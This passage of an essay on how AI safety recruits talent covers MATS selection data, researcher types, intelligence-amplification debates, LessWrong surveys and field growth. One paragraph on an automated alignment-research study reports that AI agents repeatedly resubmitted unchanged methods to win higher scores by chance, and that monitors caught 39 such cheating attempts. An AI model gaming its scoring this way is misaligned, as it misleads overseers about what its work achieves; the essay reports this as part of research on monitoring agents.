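Unlike the institute, MATS has a record of how several hundred people did in tests and how they did afterwards. Before 2026 it used a commercial coding test called CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admissions and with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. In a randomly chosen pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among those who got in, higher scores didn't go with better ratings (the correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

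The analyst concluded that MATS should drop the test or rely on it less. The data don't support going that far, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, between 57 and 71 of them in each comparison. Applicants admitted with weak coding scores probably got in because they were strong in other ways. The test could therefore be a poor guide to performance among those admitted and still help MATS choose among applicants, just as height is a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players but is useful when choosing players from the general public.

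Some evidence also favours the test. For summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 applicants because of their coding scores, although their overall scores were too low. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked five of these 14, but almost none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a coding test can find some good candidates whom other measures miss.

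Adding the rest of the application helped only a little. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Even these figures are probably too high, because a formula that combines several features will always fit sixty people partly by luck. The ratings are also imperfect, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. The four separate marks therefore mostly reflected one general impression, as MATS (2026) found in the overview of the same analysis.

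MATS thus has trouble predicting how its fellows will do over the next three months, even with references, coding scores and work samples. In 2008 Yudkowsky was trying to judge who could contribute to a problem that might take decades, often from only a conversation. MATS could identify the weakest applicants fairly reliably, since mentors almost never ranked those with the lowest scores, but the analyst called fine distinctions near the top largely guesswork. An applicant who narrowly misses a place therefore learns very little about her ability.

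### The researchers that organisations lacked

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors develop new theories and research programmes, and Christiano was one of their examples. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough of the research to be useful but mainly manage people and projects.

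Most organisations wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had long lists of experiments that needed someone to run them. Organisations with about 20 or more staff also wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted more Connectors, the type closest to the genius of the 2003 page, because a small organisation usually existed to pursue its founder's ideas. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

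Even inexperienced Iterators could contribute to a team with many experiments to run. Connectors usually needed years of reading and argument before they produced anything useful. A few interviewees believed that a measure of general intelligence, or a coding test, was enough to spot a promising Connector. Most preferred to have several experts talk with the person over weeks.

Some growing organisations noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They already had leaders with vision, so they hired the more cooperative candidates. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2009 that he could work with only a restricted set of people, a trait that such organisations would have counted against an applicant.

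In the discussion of the interviews, a commenter recalled Paul Dirac's remark that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, and thought AI safety was in a similar state. Dirac's point was that a great theorist can leave behind a method that many other people can apply. People dispute whether AI safety has such a method, but the field has had many experiments that nobody had got round to, so there has been enough work for competent people.

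By late 2025 the shortage had shifted to senior researchers who could supervise others, according to MATS's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. Many talented juniors wanted to join, but each supervisor could manage only a few before the quality of supervision fell. Organisations therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision.

An organisation with five supervisors who can each manage three people has 15 places, whether 50 good applicants apply or 500. It rejects 70 per cent of them in the first case and 97 per cent in the second, though the work is equally difficult in both. Admission to the field can therefore become much harder while the minimum ability needed for useful research stays the same or even falls. The same problem had arisen with the few places for hackers on the 2003 page.

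Employers now judge candidates differently. They told MATS that the best evidence was having worked directly with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or publications. General academic references were almost useless because, as one employer put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Watching someone do research is fairer than asking applicants to judge whether they are a "genius", and it probably predicts their performance better.

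It also disadvantages people who have had no chance to do the kind of work they are asked to show. To get a recommendation from a respected safety researcher, the programmer of 2005 would first have to find one willing to work with her. Fellowships exist partly to provide that opportunity, but they reject most applicants. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, and will take technical researchers without machine-learning experience if they show "strong reasoning and research potential". Selecting for potential still requires assumptions about ability, though they rest on better evidence than the institute had.

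The interviewees expected these standards to rise. Experienced engineers told AI coding tools when a design was bad, while junior engineers tended to accept it, and somebody later had to rewrite the program. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. If they are right, the period in which a fast, competent experimenter could easily find useful work may be short.

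### What automated researchers left to people

Some evidence on this forecast appeared in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten known faults of language models to correct, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, got a score from several public tests of the fault, and then looked for a better method.

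For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, usually within a working day. The conditions favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

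Another comparison is better evidence of which human skills are scarce. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well. For faults that researchers had already defined and learned to measure, an experienced person's opinion on where to start made no detectable difference. The agents had read the published literature first, so they still depended on earlier human research. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the people were paid $150.

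People had decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, which affected the results. When the agents worked towards a single test, they found methods that improved their score on it but didn't carry over to others, so they needed several tests that measured the same fault in different ways. People also had to set rules against cheating and check that the agents followed them. The monitors caught 39 attempts among 1,601, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

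The study doesn't prove that only people can choose the tests, because nobody asked the agents to. But agents that improve a score can't start until a score exists, so Chen and colleagues name new and rare faults as a weakness of the approach. They also limit their claims to faults that public tests or automated audits can measure. A person who notices a fault that nobody has described, or sees that a test measures the wrong thing, supplies what these agents lacked. Noticing such problems is a large part of research taste, which employers had told MATS was the most elusive skill.

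As far as anyone knows, these skills don't require an extraordinary IQ. A careful user may notice a new fault before a brilliant theorist does. But the skills are harder to teach than Python, and applicants have fewer ways to prove they have them.

### Raising human intelligence first

Yudkowsky did not accept that experiments on present-day models would solve the main problem. In June 2022 he published AGI Ruin, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that people must succeed on the first attempt with a system able to kill everyone, and that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on that one. He also wrote that reading his list and agreeing with it does not make someone a core researcher, because a core researcher would have been able to write it without prompting. This is a stricter version of his 2003 remark that the right people needed only a hint.

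But he had changed his mind about proven talent. In 2009 he had wanted olympiad medallists, but now he warned that an organisation couldn't pay celebrated geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect good work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the intended goals. Those people had excelled in fields where they could quickly find out whether they were right, and might do badly without that feedback. Critics of the olympiad plan had made much the same point to the institute ten years earlier.

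In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, in which they called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They suggested that humanity might use the time to make people more intelligent by biological means, so that somebody could eventually solve alignment. The claim about ability had become more extreme, because the institute had once looked for the few people who were good enough, and Yudkowsky, its founder, now doubted that any of them were.

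The case for this plan rests on the lack of feedback. If researchers can't safely test a method on the system that matters, they have to predict whether it will work, and today's best researchers disagree about the most basic questions. More funding for the same people might not settle these disagreements, but much more capable people might see which arguments are wrong, as a good mathematician sees a gap in a proof that her students accepted.

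In a LessWrong discussion of ways to amplify human intelligence, some supporters considered what people seven standard deviations above the mean could do. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, or about eight people alive today. Seven is about one in 780 billion, so probably nobody has ever reached it. It would correspond to an IQ of 205, which no test could measure. One participant explained that the scale was meant to include sanity and drive as well as IQ, but nobody has measured those traits on such a scale either.

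This participant thought one such person would probably be enough, and would more likely find some way to steer civilisation to safety than build a safe superintelligence directly. The participant gave the example of Einstein, who found general relativity much sooner than other physicists would have. The participant also guessed that somewhere above six standard deviations, people start to improve their own habits of thought, and each improvement makes the next one easier.

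Another participant, who also favoured amplification, wanted many such people instead of one, because a single genius has one brain and one pair of hands and might not want to work on the problem. This person saw no reason for a sudden change near six standard deviations and asked whether the other participant was making it up. The other replied, "Yeah I sorta am". That participant's evidence was an impression of the greatest geniuses, "in particular Einstein and Eliezer", and he or she later withdrew one of the estimates as too shaky. Somebody else pointed out that stone tools had improved slowly over human evolution, without any similar jump.

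Little evidence therefore supports the number seven. The more modest claim that more capable people would help is much more plausible, and the studies of olympiad contestants and precocious children support it within the range they cover. Nobody can say how far the trend continues, because there are no people above that range to study.

Time is a more serious difficulty. A child whose parents chose or edited an embryo for intelligence would need about twenty years to become a researcher, and nobody has a proven way to raise an adult's intelligence by several standard deviations. The plan therefore depends on a halt that lasts for decades. But ordinary researchers would also have those decades to work, with better tools and many more colleagues, and they might solve the problem without enhanced people, a possibility that supporters of the plan have to rule out.

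More intelligent people would also be better at building dangerous AI. Muehlhauser worried in 2012 that a gifted colleague might take secrets to Google, and a generation of much more gifted people would add to that worry. They would also need to be unusually trustworthy, and no one has proposed a way to select for that genetically.

Slow progress on alignment is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view that nobody alive can solve it, because there have been few researchers and they have had little time. He may still be right. Anyone who fully accepts his view has no reason to worry about whether she is clever enough for MATS, since it implies that the mentors reviewing her application can't solve alignment either.

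## Effects on who joined the field

The evidence on how the early claims affected recruitment consists of testimony, surveys of LessWrong readers and a few headcounts. MATS could check its tests because it kept records of its applicants, but nobody counted how many people read the 2003 recruiting page, considered applying and gave up. Nor did anyone show half of the readers a friendlier version for comparison.

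The claims could have affected entry in at least five ways:

| Possible effect | Testimony | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Able but unsure people stayed away | Several readers in 2009, some of whom later contributed | None on how many |
| Unsuitable people stayed away | Only Yudkowsky's statement that he meant to scare people off | None |
| People who wanted to join an elite applied | Very little | None |
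| People who might have done research donated instead | A few readers who remembered the advice | A 2012 survey of readers' donations |
| Established scientists dismissed the subject | One machine-learning researcher, and a graduate student's report about acquaintances | None |

The testimony is bound to be lopsided, because people who rightly concluded that they were unsuitable had no reason to announce it. The benefit Yudkowsky hoped for would therefore barely appear in it, even if that benefit was large. Few people would admit to joining for the prestige either. The closest thing to such an admission is in the replies to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, where the developer from Sweden recommended the summer programme partly because it meant five weeks with "the smartest and most dedicated people I have ever met". That is a respectable reason to apply, and the prospect of such company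 probably attracted some of the people whom talk of geniuses had frightened.

*2012 Survey Results* (2012), a report on 1,195 LessWrong readers, includes figures for how much 961 of them gave in a year to the institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that grew out of it. The average was $309, but at least three-quarters gave nothing, so most of the money came from a few large donors. Many readers had little to give, since 41 per cent were students and the median income was $35,000 among those who reported one.

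The advice to donate therefore can't have turned most readers into donors. It may still have kept some researchers out of the field, because a reader could accept that she wasn't clever enough for the work and then not donate either. People who did get involved often contributed both work and money. The institute's staff told GiveWell in 2011 that the fellows programme, which cost about $15,000 a month, had almost paid for itself in donations.

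### How able were the readers?

If hardly anyone in the audience could have done the research, discouraging them kept few capable researchers out of the field. LessWrong's surveys are the best evidence of how many could have done it, though they cover the site's readers rather than the people who read the recruiting page several years earlier.

Only 382 of the 1,195 respondents to the 2012 survey reported an IQ. Their average was 138.7, a score that about one person in 200 reaches. If the other 813 had an average IQ of 100, the average for the whole group would be 112. That is surely too low for people who read long essays about probability, but it shows how much the result depends on those who didn't answer. A similar number of respondents reported a score from an online test, and their average was 125.6.

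Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, defended the high figure at the time because it agreed with respondents' SAT scores. He later changed his mind in *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. The website he had used to convert SAT scores into IQs gave results that were too high. He also had data from Clearer Thinking, a website whose survey included real cognitive tests. People there who remembered their SAT scores scored 116 on the tests, compared with 104 for those who had forgotten them. Those who reported an earlier IQ result claimed 131 on average but scored 114. Above about 140, reported IQ had no detectable relation to test scores.

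Alexander's revised guess for LessWrong was an average IQ of about 128, which roughly one person in 30 reaches. If he is right, and the 2012 respondents followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 80 of them would have had an IQ of 146 or more, but only one or two would have reached 164. Those were the levels for donors and applicants, respectively, in the research-assistant notice that a commenter recalled in 2008. If the work required 164, the institute lost almost nobody suitable by discouraging LessWrong readers, but if 146 was enough, the readership contained many times more suitable people than the institute employed.

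Readers' occupations are easier to trust than their IQs. In the 2012 survey, 109 respondents worked in or studied mathematics, 72 academic computing and 39 AI. Another 344 had practical computing jobs, like the programmer of 2005. Seventy-one had a PhD. The median age was 26, so many could still have trained for research.

The readership was also demographically narrow. Of the respondents, 10.1 per cent were women and 0.7 per cent, or eight people, were Black. Even if all eight were American, they would have been just over 1 per cent of the American respondents, while about 13 per cent of Americans are Black.

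Women's share roughly tripled between 2009 and 2011, to 8.4 per cent, but the 2009 survey had only 166 respondents, about five of them women. In 2023 their share was 10.7 per cent of those who answered. The site's audience thus remained about nine-tenths male for more than a decade, while the field's recruiting became much more welcoming. This is some evidence that the old page was not the main reason for the imbalance.

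Staff lists can't show whether the institute made the imbalance worse. A group of seven researchers picked at random from a readership that was 10 per cent female would have included no women nearly half the time.

### Beliefs about brilliance in other fields

Researchers have studied whether talk of brilliance keeps some groups out of academic disciplines. The best-known study is *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions Across Academic Disciplines* (2015), by Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues. They wanted to explain why the share of women varies so much between disciplines, even within the sciences. In the United States, women earned about half of the doctorates in molecular biology but fewer than a fifth of those in physics. The share also varied across the humanities and social sciences, and was high in art history and low in philosophy.

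Leslie and Cimpian suspected that two beliefs together affect who enters a discipline. People in some disciplines think success requires an inborn gift, and a common stereotype is that women and Black Americans are less likely to have it. Someone who has absorbed both beliefs may decide not to enter such a discipline, and a professor who holds them may not encourage her.

To test this, they surveyed 1,820 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students in 30 disciplines at American research universities. They asked, for example, whether top scholars in the respondent's own discipline needed a special aptitude that can't be taught. They then compared each discipline's average answers with the share of women among its new PhDs. The more a discipline valued brilliance, the smaller its share of women (a correlation of about −0.60) and of Black Americans (about −0.54). The pattern did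 not hold for Asian Americans, whom the stereotype doesn't portray as lacking intellectual gifts. The disciplines' working hours and selectivity explained the differences less well.

A correlation of −0.60 means that beliefs about the need for genius could account for about 36 per cent of the variation in women's share between disciplines, but it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the variation. People might come to see a discipline as a place for geniuses because most of its members are men, or something else might affect both the beliefs and the share of women.

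Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, proposed mathematics as that other factor. They added detailed scores from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for applicants to American graduate schools, and found that women's share of a discipline varied with its mathematical content. Once they accounted for this, beliefs about brilliance no longer predicted women's share.

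Cimpian and Leslie, in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, replied that the critics' calculation had a serious flaw called collinearity, which arises when the possible causes rise and fall together. If every highly mathematical discipline also valued brilliance, for example, no formula could determine which of the two kept women away. Cimpian and Leslie said the critics' models exceeded the recommended limit for collinearity more than a hundredfold, and that beliefs about brilliance still predicted the share of women in a discipline in several analyses that avoided the problem.

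Thirty disciplines are too few to settle this dispute, because so many of their characteristics are correlated. Later studies measured the beliefs in other ways. *Women are underrepresented in fields where success is believed to require brilliance* (Meyer, Cimpian and Leslie, 2015) surveyed the public instead of academics, and again found fewer women in the fields that people associated with brilliance. In 2016 Daniel Storage and colleagues, including Cimpian and Leslie, searched more than 14 million student reviews of teachers for the words "brilliant" and "genius". Fields where students used these words more often had fewer women and Black Americans among their PhDs.

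These studies found the same correlation but didn't show what causes it. In 2018 Lin Bian, Leslie, Cimpian and Mary Murphy reported several experiments, which can test causes. They showed people descriptions of opportunities such as internships, some stressing brilliance and others dedication. The emphasis on brilliance reduced women's interest relative to men's. These experiments resemble the recruiting page more closely than a survey of professors does, because the researchers changed the message and left the work the same. However, much of this research comes from one group of collaborators, and being interested in a description is very different from choosing a career.

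The research applies to AI safety only by analogy. Leslie and Cimpian studied large, established disciplines and measured the make-up of each one, not its size, so they would not have detected a warning that shrank a field by putting off men and women equally. The institute also recruited from computing, mathematics and philosophy, where women were already scarce. And it told readers openly that they would probably not be good enough, while most professors leave their students to work out what the discipline values. An explicit warning might have a stronger effect than a general belief, but nobody has measured this in AI safety.

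The analogy makes it more plausible that any loss of able people fell more heavily on women and Black readers. The readers who described their doubts in 2009 were the ones who eventually wrote in, and groups stereotyped as less gifted may have had more doubts to overcome.

### What a warning saves and what it loses

A page that discourages applicants could be worthwhile even if it drives away some good people, because it saves time reading applications. Whether it is depends on how many suitable and unsuitable people it deters. In an invented example, 1,000 people read the page, and 20 of them are able enough for the work.

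| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Able people who apply | 10 | 18 |
| Other people who apply | 98 | 392 |
| Able share of applicants | 9.3% | 4.4% |

With the warning, the institute avoids reading 294 unsuitable applications but loses eight able recruits. The warning is worthwhile only if the effort of reading each application exceeds about 1/37 of a recruit's value. If a recruit does 2,000 hours of useful work, that means more than 54 hours per application. Even a careful interviewer would struggle to spend that long on someone who was clearly unsuitable.

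The institute could easily misread this result. With the warning, nearly one applicant in ten is able, about twice the proportion without it. Staff would see better applications and waste less time, but they would never meet the eight people the warning had deterred, so they would probably conclude that the page was working.

The example favours the warning in one respect, because it assumes the warning deters three-quarters of the other would-be applicants but only 44 per cent of the able ones. If the warning deterred 44 per cent of both groups, it would prevent just 174 applications for the same loss of recruits, and it would be worthwhile only if avoiding each application were worth more than about 1/22 of a recruit.

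The calculation also assumes that the institute recognises unsuitable people once they apply. Suppose instead that it mistakenly hires one in twenty of them. It would then make about 20 bad hires without the warning and about five with it. Dropping the warning would add eight able recruits but also about 15 bad ones, so the warning is worth giving if a bad hire does more than about half as much harm as an able recruit does good. This argument for the warning is serious for a team about to run a seed AI but weak for a summer fellowship.

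The harm also depends on the number of posts. An institute with five posts that can identify the best applicants will fill them from the ten able people who apply despite the warning, so it loses little by missing the other eight. The Singularity Institute had no such surplus of able applicants around 2010, so each able reader it frightened away could have been a real loss.

### How quickly the field grew

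The available headcounts don't all measure the same thing, but the growth they show is far too large for differences in counting to explain.

| Date | Group counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Confirmed members of the institute's development team | 2 |
| February 2011 | The institute's salaried full-time staff | 4 |
| End of 2016 | Research fellows at MIRI | 7 |
| End of 2016 | Technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind | 3 to 4 |
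| 2022 | Technical safety posts at known organisations | About 300 |
| 2025 | Technical safety posts at known organisations | About 600 |

The figures for 2016, from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), are estimates, as are the later ones. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work in 2025, up from about 100 in 2022. The 2025 total leaves out many academics and Chinese groups whose work would qualify. It probably also overcounts people at broad policy institutes, where only some staff work on the dangers of advanced AI. It counts posts at organisations, so it doesn't show what share of the field is female or has a doctorate.

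Of about 620 technical positions in 2025, only about 12 were at organisations classed as working on theory or the foundations of agency, the kind of research for which MIRI had wanted exceptional mathematicians. MIRI had become an advocacy organisation by then. Most of the field's growth was in types of work that barely existed when Yudkowsky wrote the recruiting page, so the growth can't show that his standard was wrong for the work he had in mind.

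### Other reasons the field stayed small

Lack of money is the most obvious rival explanation for the years before 2015, because a friendlier recruiting page could not have funded salaries. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all of the work in the field, on a combined $1.75 million a year. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had safety programmes.

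A lack of money doesn't fully explain why there were so few safety researchers, because the institute wasn't asking for more funding in early 2011. According to GiveWell's notes, Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality at the time, Michael Vassar was planning a panel of experts to sort out confused subjects such as nutrition, and Anna Salamon was trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals. The fourth salaried employee was the chief operating officer. The notes mention the fellows as the people then trying to model friendliness. So one reason for the small number of safety researchers was that the institute had given most of its best-known people other work.

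The field's low academic standing probably mattered a great deal. When Karnofsky said that eminent AI researchers mostly ignored the institute's arguments, its staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had both made their money in internet companies, as their most impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to those arguments, without finding one, but his support could not help a doctoral student who needed a supervisor and a journal. Even a student who had no doubts about her ability had good reason to choose another topic. The institute was partly responsible for this low standing, so this explanation overlaps with the claim that its tone repelled scientists. But a new subject with few publications would have had the same difficulty under a more modest leader.

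Location was a smaller obstacle. In 2012, 45 per cent of the survey's respondents lived outside the United States. They could visit the institute in California fairly easily, but anyone who wanted to stay needed a visa and an income. By 2025 people could also do this work in London, Cambridge or Beijing.

Many people also didn't know that the work existed, or didn't think it was urgent. Yorick, the 18-year-old who asked Salamon for advice, had read many of the essays and watched videos about existential risk, but had "never realized that people were actually working on these problems". Many of the machine-learning researchers Kaufman questioned in 2017 for *Yudkowsky and MIRI* didn't know of any such effort either. Even in LessWrong's 2012 survey, only 13.5 per cent of respondents picked unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, while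 23 per cent picked an engineered pandemic. About 8 per cent hadn't heard of Yudkowsky's main essays before taking the survey. The claims about intelligence can't have deterred people who never came across them, or who would have chosen a different problem anyway.

The timing also suggests that the warning was not the main obstacle. By the end of 2009, Salamon was publicly urging hesitant readers to apply, yet two organisations still did almost all the work in 2014. Growth accelerated after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject more respectable and Musk's donation began to pay for research in 2015 and 2016. This comparison is imperfect, because Muehlhauser was still asking for "superhero mathematicians" in 2012, and people who felt welcome in 2010 might have needed several years of training. Machine learning was also improving quickly, which gave researchers more to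 work on and made the danger easier to believe. But if discouragement had been the main obstacle, Salamon's invitation should have drawn more than 19 emails by the time she mentioned a count.

In such a small field, though, a minor cause could have had a large effect. At the end of 2016, MIRI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had only about a dozen full-time technical safety researchers. Eight more, the number lost in the invented example, would have increased that group by about two-thirds. They could also have supervised some of the people who arrived later, when supervisors were scarcer than applicants. There is no record that the early claims kept eight such people out of the field, but a loss of that size would barely show up in the surveys and headcounts.
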